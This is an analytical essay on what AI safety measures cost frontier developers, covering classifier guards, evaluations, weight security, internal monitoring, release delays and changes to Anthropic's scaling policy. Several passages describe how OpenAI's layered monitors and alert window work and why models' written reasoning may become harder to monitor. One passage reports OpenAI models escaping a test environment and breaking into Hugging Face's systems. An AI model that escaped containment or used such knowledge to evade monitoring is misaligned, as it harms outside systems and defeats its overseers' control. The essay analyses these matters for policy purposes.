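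In cybersecurity, an attacker and a customer with a contract can send the same request. O’Shei points out that finding a flaw takes the same reasoning as writing an exploit for it. Someone hired by a bank to test its systems by breaking into them needs to ask exactly what a criminal would ask. Even a perfect classifier couldn't tell the two apart from the request alone, because they differ in who is asking and whether the system's owner agreed.

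So better engineering can remove most of the cost of safeguards against weapons misuse, but much less of the cost of safeguards against cyber misuse. The table lists the main differences.

| | Biological and chemical weapons | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Honest demand for the blocked help | Small | Large |
| Can the request alone reveal the purpose? | Often | Often not |
| Main way to reduce false refusals | A more accurate classifier | Checks on the customer |
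| Published cost | Computing and refusal rates from Anthropic | Completion rates on OpenAI's own test requests |

The distinction isn't perfectly sharp. Anthropic has promised to keep its weapons guard at least as robust as the first version, but it also exempts trusted users from it. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for the life sciences, lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards. As models become more useful in laboratories, safeguards for biology may become more like those for cybersecurity. Weapons guards that cover more kinds of weapon also refuse more traffic. Anthropic's improved guard refused 1.74% of traffic when it covered all four kinds, more than four times the 0.38% that the chemical guard added.

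Both kinds of guard are continuing expenses. OpenAI keeps a team on call around the clock to deal with newly discovered ways past Astra's safeguards. When it prepared GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, it found that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well, and it had to adjust what they would refuse, according to the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). He credits the company with reporting this plainly. A developer that releases a model every few months has to do this work several times a year.

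The competitive loss, L, also differs between the two. A developer that drops its weapons guard gains few customers, so its rivals face little pressure to follow, but one that relaxed its cybersecurity guard could win business from security teams tired of refusals. According to the analyst firm Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all now restrict their most capable security models to vetted customers. While that lasts, a frustrated customer would not find a much better option among the three, so each can refuse advanced requests without losing much business. If one of them opened its best model to everyone, the other two would lose much more business by refusing the same requests.

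## What evaluations, security and internal monitoring cost

Testing a model, protecting its weights from theft and monitoring its behavior inside the company drive few customers away, because customers don't see these measures the way they see a refused request. The measures mostly take staff time and computing power and cause delays, and the figures for them are rougher than those for classifier guards. The clearest figure comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which puts the computing power needed to monitor the company's own models at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. The highest levels of security would be far more burdensome, because a developer would have to slow down or stop to reach them. Evaluations are probably the least burdensome, although they can delay a release.

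### What a round of testing involves

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Its staff might start with written questions about laboratory work, which a computer can mark within hours. But a model sometimes does worse on a test than it could, for example because it refuses to answer, so the staff try to draw out its full abilities, which developers call elicitation. They might train a copy of the model not to refuse and give it a web browser. Biologists then question the model at length and judge whether its advice would work.

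The most expensive kind of test is a trial with people. Some volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with the model's help, others attempt it without, and researchers compare the results. A trial can take months.

Someone then has to interpret the results. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists other sources the company may use besides its tests, including literature reviews, market analyses, advice from internal and external experts, and experience with models it has already released. Most of this is skilled work that a company can't speed up by buying more chips.

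Computing seems to be a smaller expense. Anthropic's original policy set aside 1% of compute for elicitation, which means drawing out a model's abilities. If that meant 1% of the cost of training, a model that cost $500 million to train would need $5 million for elicitation. The policy doesn't show what Anthropic actually spent. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, explaining that specific methods can go out of date, and instead required its staff to try as hard at elicitation as a likely attacker would.

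### Why Anthropic tested less often

The same revision is the best evidence on staff costs. Anthropic had promised to assess a model comprehensively after every three months of accumulated improvements following its initial training, and it changed the interval to six months. A model also needed a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing power.

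According to Anthropic, the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods. If a team needs eight weeks for each round, for example, four rounds a year take 32 weeks and leave 20 for improving its tests. Two rounds a year would leave 36.

This suggests that specialist staff were in short supply. Anthropic didn't blame the price of computing or pressure from rivals. Its explanation is plausible, although a company that wants to test less often has good reason to say that the change will improve its testing, and Anthropic could have tried to hire a second team. The explanation also fits the prediction that companies rewrite promises they find expensive to keep, though the expense here was probably small compared with the cost of training a model.

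### Do evaluations get cheaper with practice?

A developer can reuse a set of automated questions on its next model for very little money, but only until models answer nearly all of them correctly. After that, the test can't be used to distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. Anthropic found that its most accurate tests changed so often that having its board approve them in advance was impractical.

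Testing also becomes harder as a model approaches a threshold. A cheap test is enough to rule out serious danger if the model can't answer basic questions about growing bacteria. But once it answers them all, the developer needs to find out whether a novice using the model could do the work in a real laboratory.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its safety policy, says the company brought in stronger protections that May because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, he says, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite much more work, including a well-funded randomised trial. Adding the protections early guarded against a possible danger, but Anthropic may have paid for protections it didn't yet need.

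Besides dangerous abilities, developers now also test a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people or other models try to provoke bad behaviour. Each has gaps, so a careful company has to pay for all three.

### Outside testers and the wait for results

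Outside testing takes up the developer's staff time even when someone else pays the testers. When the UK government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards, the company built special configurations of its systems for the testers. The institute found more than a dozen weaknesses and wrote a detailed report on each, and OpenAI's staff had to decide how serious each one was. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforces its rules, and others to train its classifiers further. If a dozen such reports each occupied two engineers for a week, they would take almost half a year of one engineer's time.

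Part of that work is fixing a faulty safeguard, which the company would have had to do anyway if an attacker had found the fault first. Counting all the hours therefore overstates the net cost of outside testing.

For a developer in a close race, waiting for test results may cost more than the testing. Anthropic's current policy avoids much of the wait. The company will ask outside reviewers to comment on its risk reports within 30 days, but it doesn't promise to wait for their comments before deciding what to do. The policy requires such a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Anthropic also publishes the reports on a separate schedule instead of with each new model. A review therefore might not delay Anthropic at all, but a reviewer may report a serious mistake when the model is already on sale.

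OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, the document would be a safety case, a full argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration. If it became a firm rule, a late document would delay training as well as release, and expensive chips might sit idle.

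### Levels of security

In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, described five levels of security for model weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers looking for an easy target, and level 3 organised criminals and dishonest employees. Level 4 should withstand routine hacking operations by the most capable states, and level 5 the operations those states care about most.

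Anthropic uses its own scale and currently applies AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Besides classifier guards, Anthropic lists access controls for trusted users, internal testing that tries to break the guards, rewards for outsiders who break them, intelligence about attackers, and security controls on the model weights.

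Karnofsky explains why ASL-3 took so much effort. Engineers had to build the safeguards into the systems that serve customers and keep them running cheaply. Other staff handled complaints, decided which customers to exempt, and made sure that companies offering Anthropic's models on their own platforms ran the same safeguards. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous.

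The security work centred on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's network. Because model weights are very large files, a thief limited to one megabyte a second would need about 23 days to copy a two-terabyte file, which gives the security team time to notice. But an engineer with a good reason to move a large file also has to wait or get permission.

Anthropic's policy doesn't include cost figures for these measures, so we can't say how much money or how many staff ASL-3 required. Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have made its models so resistant to misuse without something like its safety policy, but he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. If he is right, the company spent more on keeping a promise than it expected to gain, which the environmental studies never clearly found. He works for Anthropic and advised on the work, so he isn't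 neutral, but his doubts about its value make his account more believable.

Anthropic also made the standard easier to meet by dropping the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders in the same month that it put ASL-3 into effect. It argued that few employees could steal the weights, whereas a single method of bypassing the model's safeguards could give many people dangerous help. This argument is reasonable for biological weapons. The change also spared Anthropic some of the most disruptive security measures, since a company can protect itself from its own researchers only by restricting what they can do.

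### Why the highest levels are out of reach

Anthropic's earlier policy seemed to require protection against state hackers once its models became capable enough, and its leaders thought the models could reach that point within about two years. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. For instance, the company might be able to offer its models only in very limited settings. He also cites RAND's judgement that security level 5 isn't currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

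His claim is mostly about speed. A government laboratory might come much closer to level 5 if it kept its computers off the internet, vetted everyone who entered and accepted slower research. An AI company that did the same would struggle to serve millions of customers or release a new model every few months. Most of the cost would therefore be L, the business lost to faster rivals, rather than equipment and guards.

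Anthropic now recommends security roughly in line with RAND's level 4 for the whole industry, but does not promise to reach it alone. Karnofsky helped write that change and has an interest in defending it. But RAND's judgement on level 5, which he cites, is independent of Anthropic, and it is hard to see how a company could build such defences while hiring, expanding and sending its models to customers around the world.

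Security can also slow a developer down well before that point. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then stopped its most advanced models from running code or using the internet in its research clusters, and checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It separated risky programs from one another and from the internet, and removed shared services that an attacker might exploit. OpenAI took these steps to contain its models, but many of the same barriers also help protect model weights from theft.

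OpenAI said the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In mid-August, a significant number of its projects involving Astra were still waiting to move to the new systems. L is clearly not close to zero for a rebuilt research network, though it may be for a lock on a server room.

Much of this expense is one-off, because a company that has rebuilt its network can use it for the next model too. Each level of security also becomes cheaper to maintain with practice, and OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon. But attackers will have better models too, so a company may have to keep moving to a higher level just to stay as safe as it was.

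### What OpenAI's 20% covers

Internal monitoring means that a developer watches its own models while staff train, test and use them. OpenAI used to focus its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. In August 2026, during a partial halt to training, it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, such as a program that runs code. It also monitors all other work in which Astra uses tools.

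OpenAI's system works in stages. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing. The investigators examine the model's actions, its written reasoning and what happened before and after, for signs that it was stealing data, entering systems without permission or trying to disable safeguards. By late October the system had four automated layers below the human staff, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

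The 20% is a share of the inference computing that OpenAI monitors. Inference means running a model to produce output. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts thousands of tasks and the developer then adjusts its weights. Only the attempts are inference. So if the attempts in one training run cost $50 million, monitoring them would cost about $10 million, however much the company spent on adjusting the weights.

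OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the inference it monitors, but says the cost varies a lot between different kinds of work. The effect on its total computing bill depends on how much of its computing it monitors, which the company hasn't disclosed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Monitoring would add 2% to the total if monitored inference made up a tenth of OpenAI's computing, and 10% if it made up half.

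A spokesperson said the 20% figure reflected internal research and that OpenAI wouldn't pass the cost on to customers. The figure therefore excludes the monitor OpenAI later put on customers' use of Astra.

### The half-hour alarm

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying behaviour. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. If both steps take the full half hour, a model could carry on for an hour after the system first detected a problem. That is quick for a large company, but a model that works much faster than a person could do a lot in that time.

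The 20% doesn't include the cost of the people who answer these alerts. A week has 168 hours, so a company needs more than four full-time staff to keep one person on duty at all times, or about 13 to keep one on duty from each of the three teams. Their salaries are small next to the computing bill, but they need to know the systems well enough to judge an alarm at any hour.

False alarms cost more if they stop a large training run. Suppose a run uses 50,000 chips that cost $3 an hour each. A two-hour pause would waste $300,000, and one such pause a week would waste more than $15 million a year. Staff who see many false alarms will also be tempted to clear alarms too quickly.

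### Whether monitoring will get cheaper

Anthropic removed most of the computing overhead of its classifier guard by screening first with a detector that uses little compute, which gives some reason for optimism about the overhead of monitoring. But OpenAI's monitor already starts with such detectors, so OpenAI has probably made the most obvious saving. OpenAI's investigators also have a harder job than Anthropic's guard, because they must follow a long series of actions and work out what the model was trying to do.

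Models may also become harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors partly rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports an OpenAI study in which better initial training and some design changes improved models' ability to reason without writing anything down. The team also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could improve models' control over what they write. Both abilities are imperfect signs of how easy a model is to monitor, but the team concluded that monitoring will get harder as models become more intelligent.

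If models' written reasoning becomes less reliable, developers will need to examine the models' actions and internal activity more closely, which will probably take more computing. Cheaper chips won't necessarily reduce monitoring's share of the cost, because they make the monitored work cheaper too. That share will fall only if monitors become more efficient faster than models become harder to understand, which I wouldn't count on.

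### Which of the three costs most

None of the figures is a full, measured cost.

| Measure | Best available figure | Kind of evidence | Does the cost fall with practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security against top state hackers | Possibly years of paused or restricted work | Karnofsky's judgement | Not soon |
| Security at today's levels | None in money or staff | Developers' descriptions of the work | Yes for each level, but the level needed rises |
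| Internal monitoring | About 20% of monitored inference computing | OpenAI's estimate | Uncertain |
| Evaluations | 1% of compute for elicitation | A rule that Anthropic dropped in 2024 | Yes for repeated tests, no for new ones |

I would rank security first, even at today's levels, because it has already delayed research at OpenAI. Monitoring comes second because it takes a large share of computing power that the company could otherwise use for research. I am least certain about ranking evaluations last, because the 1% and the 20% are shares of different things, and a developer that had to wait two months for a human trial before every release might lose more in business than it spends on monitoring.

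Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is still paying for any of these measures. A developer that halved its monitoring would free up computing power the same day, and no customer would notice. The penalty for breaking a promise to maintain these measures is therefore small unless employees object or outsiders can inspect the records.

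## What falling behind costs a frontier developer

Releasing a model two weeks late would probably cost a company with about $50 billion in annual revenue around $230 million. The company would pay close to that much each year for a classifier guard that adds 1% to the computing behind its products. A three-month delay that drove away a tenth of its customers could cost $4.5 billion to $10.5 billion, depending on how long they stayed away. These estimates rest on several assumptions because nobody has measured the cost of a real safety delay.

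### The money at stake

OpenAI and Anthropic are the easiest developers to study because AI is almost their whole business. Google and Meta can fund AI with advertising revenue, so a bad year for their models threatens them less.

The table shows OpenAI's and Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026. Most of OpenAI's figures come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), and its operating loss comes from *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Most of Anthropic's figures come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

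| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | Almost 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

The adjusted margin leaves out some expenses. Anthropic's, for example, excludes staff pay in shares and the cost of matching employees' donations to charity.

The revenue gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is probably smaller than it looks. Anthropic counts the full value of sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Reports in September put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion, but the company's own method gives $50 billion, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*.

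OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September and still about $50 billion at the end of November, 20% below the company's expectations, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Annualized revenue is an estimate of a year's sales from a recent period, so it is higher than actual sales when a company is growing. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last a little under three years at that rate.

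Anthropic has more cash coming in but has also promised to spend far more than it earns. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, including $121 billion for Google's cloud. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, although the payments are spread over roughly two decades. Anthropic has to pay for these computers even while a finished model waits for a safety test.

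Investors value Anthropic and OpenAI on the expectation that they will keep growing. Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19, raising $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). OpenAI was raising money that month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off its listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). By December, OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion round, even after lowering the amount and the valuation it wanted.

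A fall in valuation can cost a developer much less than it costs its owners on paper. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, its owners would lose $125 billion on paper, but the company would have to give new investors only about 1.8% of its shares for $20 billion, instead of 1.6%. OpenAI would be in greater danger if investors refused to invest at all, since it still spends about twice what it earns.

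### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found in July 2026 that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. First place has changed hands 17 times since early 2024, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder.

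The next table uses the scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026 to show the most recent of these changes.

| Model | Developer | Release | Score | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | November 18, 2025 | 153.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | 154.2 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | February 5, 2026 | 155.9 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | February 19, 2026 | 156.6 | 14 |
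| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | March 5, 2026 | 157.7 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 23, 2026 | 159.4 | Still first in late May |

Two of the five changes in the lead only replaced one OpenAI model with another. Each new leader beat the last by less than two points, while the uncertainty in each score is several points, so some of these models may not have been better than the ones they replaced.

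The top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a two-week delay amounts to about half a point, which is too small to measure with the index. A three-month delay amounts to 3.5 points, slightly more than the difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The index relies partly on test results from developers, who may pick flattering ones, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects independent results. LMArena instead ranks models by people's votes on which of two answers they prefer. According to Aigazine, the average leader in that ranking stays in first place for about 35 days and drops out of the top five within five months.

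A developer also has to worry about models that anyone can download. Epoch AI's Edwards and Emberson (2026) report in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the best of these trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in early 2026, up from three months in October 2025. The average gap was 8 points, and closed models would take about seven months to gain that much at their usual pace, so the real lag may be longer than four months. Chinese models, many of them free to download, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI.

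The leading developer would therefore probably lose first place if it released nothing for three months, and its paid product might then be only about a month ahead of a free one.

### How quickly customers follow

Losing first place on an index matters commercially only if customers leave. There seems to be no independent measure of how many do, but the companies' sales give a rough idea.

OpenAI's revenue grew 18% in the second quarter and almost 50% in the third, as it released new models, cut prices and sold more AI agents. Anthropic's growth slowed over the same period from 144% to 47%. New spending can apparently shift between developers within a few months. Even so, Anthropic's lead in quarterly revenue widened in the third quarter, when it added about $5.4 billion and OpenAI added $3.3 billion.

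Customers seem to move existing spending more slowly. Several early testers disliked GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November, and one did not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. Yet OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed level. The lack of growth can't be entirely due to the model, since sales were already flat in October.

Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that the customers it had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total, even after accounting for those who left. Many customers could still have left, and a customer can keep paying Anthropic while giving most of its new work to a rival. About 250 customers each paid Anthropic more than $10 million in the past year, so losing a few of them would matter more than losing thousands of small customers.

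Some customers can switch to another developer's model in minutes. Forlini reports that Google's latest model is gaining share on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send the same request to many companies' models. A bank that has spent six months connecting a model to its records is less likely to switch just because a rival's model scores one point higher.

A developer doesn't seem to need first place on the index to succeed commercially. Anthropic made none of the six models in the table, but it overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue for the first time in the second quarter of 2026.

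### Overheads and delays compared

Imagine a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue that has to choose between several safety measures. The comparison needs four assumptions.

OpenAI's adjusted costs in the third quarter were about $21 billion, or $84 billion a year. Suppose our developer spends at that annual rate, including $20 billion on computing to serve customers and $40 billion on computing for research. The split is a guess, but computing is a large part of the total. Close to half of the $34 billion OpenAI spent in 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

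Suppose also that the developer's next model would add $10 billion a year to its revenue. This is a fairly generous estimate. OpenAI's sales rose by the equivalent of $13 billion a year in the third quarter, but price cuts and new products contributed to that rise, and sales didn't increase in the next two months.

During a delay, the developer keeps selling its older models, so it loses only the extra revenue from the new one. For each dollar of revenue it loses, it also saves 40 cents in computing costs ($20 billion divided by $50 billion), so its net loss is 60 cents.

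A two-week delay then costs $10 billion × 2/52 × 0.6, or about $230 million. A three-month delay costs $10 billion × 1/4 × 0.6, or $1.5 billion, if no customers leave. If a tenth of them leave, the developer loses another $5 billion × 0.6, or $3 billion, for each year they stay away.

| Safety measure | Cost |
|---|---|
| 1% overhead on serving customers | $0.2 billion a year |
| 20% overhead on research computing | $8 billion a year |
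| Two-week delay, no customers lost | $0.23 billion once |
| Three-month delay, no customers lost | $1.5 billion once |
| Three-month delay, a tenth of customers lost for one year | $4.5 billion |
| Three-month delay, a tenth of customers lost for three years | $10.5 billion |

The 20% row is an upper limit because OpenAI's estimate of the cost of monitoring its own models applies only to the inference it monitors. If that inference made up a quarter of research computing, monitoring would cost $2 billion. But a company that needs extra computing quickly may pay more for it. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing, which it says costs significantly more than computing under its long contracts.

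The cost of a delay depends mostly on how many customers leave and for how long. If none leave, even a three-month delay costs less than a year of monitoring at either price. If a tenth leave, the delay costs more than the full $8 billion monitoring bill once they have been gone for a little over two years. If those customers would have doubled their spending every year, losing them for three years would bring the delay's total cost to $22.5 billion.

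These figures assume that the developer delays only the release of a finished model and continues its research. If it also stops training and its research computers sit idle, it wastes about $1.5 billion in two weeks and $10 billion in three months, not counting lost customers. It could reduce the waste by using the computers for safety research or to serve customers. But a promise to pause training is probably much harder to keep than a promise to delay a release for the same length of time.

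### Why the stakes may be smaller than they look

The assumption that a tenth of customers would leave may be too pessimistic. OpenAI's customers didn't leave in large numbers when it released a disappointing model, and they would have even less reason to leave over a model that arrived a few weeks late.

Growth is also slowing, so a company gives up less by waiting. Competition has lowered prices too, so a developer that rushes out a model may have to sell it cheaply. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue to lower prices on new models and contract discounts.

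When a careful company calculates the cost of caution, it should subtract the accident losses it expects to avoid. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, the document that describes the company to investors, that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Suppose an accident would cost our imaginary developer $50 billion, or one year's revenue. The two-week delay would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of that accident by about half a percentage point. A three-month delay that cost $4.5 billion would have to lower it by nine percentage points, which few safety tests could plausibly do.

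The argument that safety is good business is quite strong for short delays, but for long ones it holds only if an accident is very likely or the company takes harm to other people into account.

### Why they may be larger

All these figures cover AI models only as products. Developers also use their models to build the next ones, so a company that delays internal use of its best model may fall behind in research as well as in sales.

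By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, and engineers were producing about eight times as much code as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that this kind of self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it.

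Faster research would make each month of delay more costly. At 14 points a year, a company three months behind trails by 3.5 points. If AI made research ten times as fast for everyone, the same delay would put the company 35 points behind, about the difference between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Even customers who barely notice a 3.5-point gap would notice one that large.

The gap could also widen if discoveries build on one another. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes Anthropic on its methods for getting more out of the same computing power. Anthropic claims that these methods "stack", are hard for others to copy, and may multiply faster once Claude can find them by itself.

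Anthropic was selling shares, so it had good reason to describe its lead as lasting. Producing eight times as much code also doesn't mean making eight times as much progress. Epoch AI's index rose in a fairly straight line while AI was taking over much of the programming, although that trend predates the strongest models of late 2026. Rivals can also hire each other's staff and work out each other's methods, which would help explain why leads have been short. But Anthropic also told investors that it may soon meet its safety policy's definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. If its managers believe this, even wrongly, they will see a three-month pause as far more dangerous than it appears from the table.

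A developer that falls behind also loses influence over policy, a cost that doesn't appear in its accounts. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and the chair of Google DeepMind all endorsed slower development on one Saturday in September 2026. Lawmakers were debating new rules at the time, and the statements were news because these people ran the four biggest developers. The head of the tenth-biggest would have had much less effect. A company that believes it would write better rules than its rivals may consider its loss of influence a loss to the public, though each of the four could believe the same about itself.

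### Why nobody can trace lost revenue to a safety delay

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. Two months later it released Fable, a version with more safeguards, according to Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*. Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% that quarter, its fastest growth of the year. But revenue might have grown even faster without the delay. A developer is most likely to hold back an unusually powerful model, and a company with such a model is probably doing well anyway.

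Anthropic's slower third quarter is just as hard to explain. Mowshowitz suggests that users disliked several of its models, that Fable had problems with data retention, that OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and that business may be slower in summer. OpenAI also changed its models, prices and products within a few months, after delaying Astra for safety work. A quarterly total can't isolate the effect of a few weeks' delay from these other factors.

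It is also hard to tell how much investment a developer loses because of safety work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic then raised $81 billion on the stock market, while OpenAI struggled to raise $20 billion privately. That could make the postponement the most expensive safety decision any developer has made. But OpenAI was also losing more than $10 billion a quarter, which is a good reason not to go public regardless of safety work.

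A better estimate would need records of what individual customers spent each week before, during and after a delay, preferably including what they spent with rivals. Researchers could then compare customers who were waiting for the new model with similar ones who had no use for it. Developers have some of these records, but publishing them would show competitors which customers they could win.

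## How the commitments changed when the frameworks were rewritten

Successive versions of a company's safety framework show which promises it was still willing to make, although its accounts can't show what it gave up for safety. Anthropic has the longest record, with nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. It kept the protections it had already built, but withdrew its implied promise to pause and its promise to protect its model weights against state hackers regardless of what its rivals did. Those were probably the most expensive promises in the policy, so the record fits the prediction that companies rewrite costly promises. But Anthropic had already carried out most of the promises it retained, which may be the real reason it retained them.

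### The promise to pause and its exception

In its first policy, Anthropic set out AI Safety Levels, with stricter protections for more capable models. It would pause development and release if it couldn't put the next level's protections in place in time. It defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above mostly undefined, because the models that would need them were still several generations away.

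Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections.

The policy always had an exception, however, and Anthropic made it much wider in October 2024. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), compares the two versions. The 2023 exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only after consulting government authorities. The 2024 exception applied whenever another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic could then lower its own protections, arguing that this would add little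 to the risk. In return, it promised to press the US government for regulation.

In 2023, Anthropic would probably not have been freed from its promise just because a rival released a poorly guarded model that could help people make biological weapons. From October 2024, such a release could have freed it, even if the rival was only careless. According to GovAI, this exception was in a footnote, so anyone who read only the summary would have missed it.

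Anthropic made smaller changes during these years that loosened some commitments and tightened others. In 2024 it stopped automatically requiring stronger protections for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help, and decided to test such models further instead. It also dropped a promise to protect its less capable models against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. But it also added thresholds for models that could speed up AI research or help state weapons programs.

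### What Anthropic kept and gave up in version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote almost the whole policy in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. The table compares the promises Anthropic made before the rewrite with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and was still current in early December.

| What happened | Promise before February 2026 | Promise in July 2026 |
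|---|---|---|
| Kept | Level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons | Maintain or improve them, whatever rivals do |
| Kept | A responsible officer and a way for staff to report breaches | Much the same |
| Weakened | Extra duties once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Extra duties once AI doubles the pace of progress or could replace all the company's researchers |
| Made conditional | Security against state hackers for the most capable models | A recommendation to the industry, which could bind Anthropic only through its competitor clauses |
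| Dropped | A general promise to pause if protections aren't ready | Delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Dropped | Protections specified two levels ahead | Protections specified one level ahead |
| Added | None | Regular Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases |
| Added | None | A public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| Added | None | An effort to match a rival's better protection if the cost is similar |

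Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks without giving a reason. GovAI suggests that the company may have come to think they were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic's old and new policies both take account of rivals, so the change may look smaller than it is. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start from strong protections and could lower them if its rivals were lax. Now it starts from weaker protections and will raise them if its rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

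The starting point matters most when Anthropic knows little about its rivals. Suppose a competitor won't reveal how it protects its model weights. Under the 2024 exception, Anthropic would have struggled to show that the competitor's protections were weaker, so it would have had to keep its own protections strong. Under the 2026 policy, it can't show that the competitor's protections are strong, so it doesn't have to go beyond its own plans. Developers keep many details of their security secret, so this situation could be common.

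### Reports and goals that need not delay a model

Anthropic added the Risk Reports and the Roadmap partly to make up for what it removed. In a Risk Report, it must describe the dangers it considered, the evidence about its models, and the protections in place, then judge the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. It has promised to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous.

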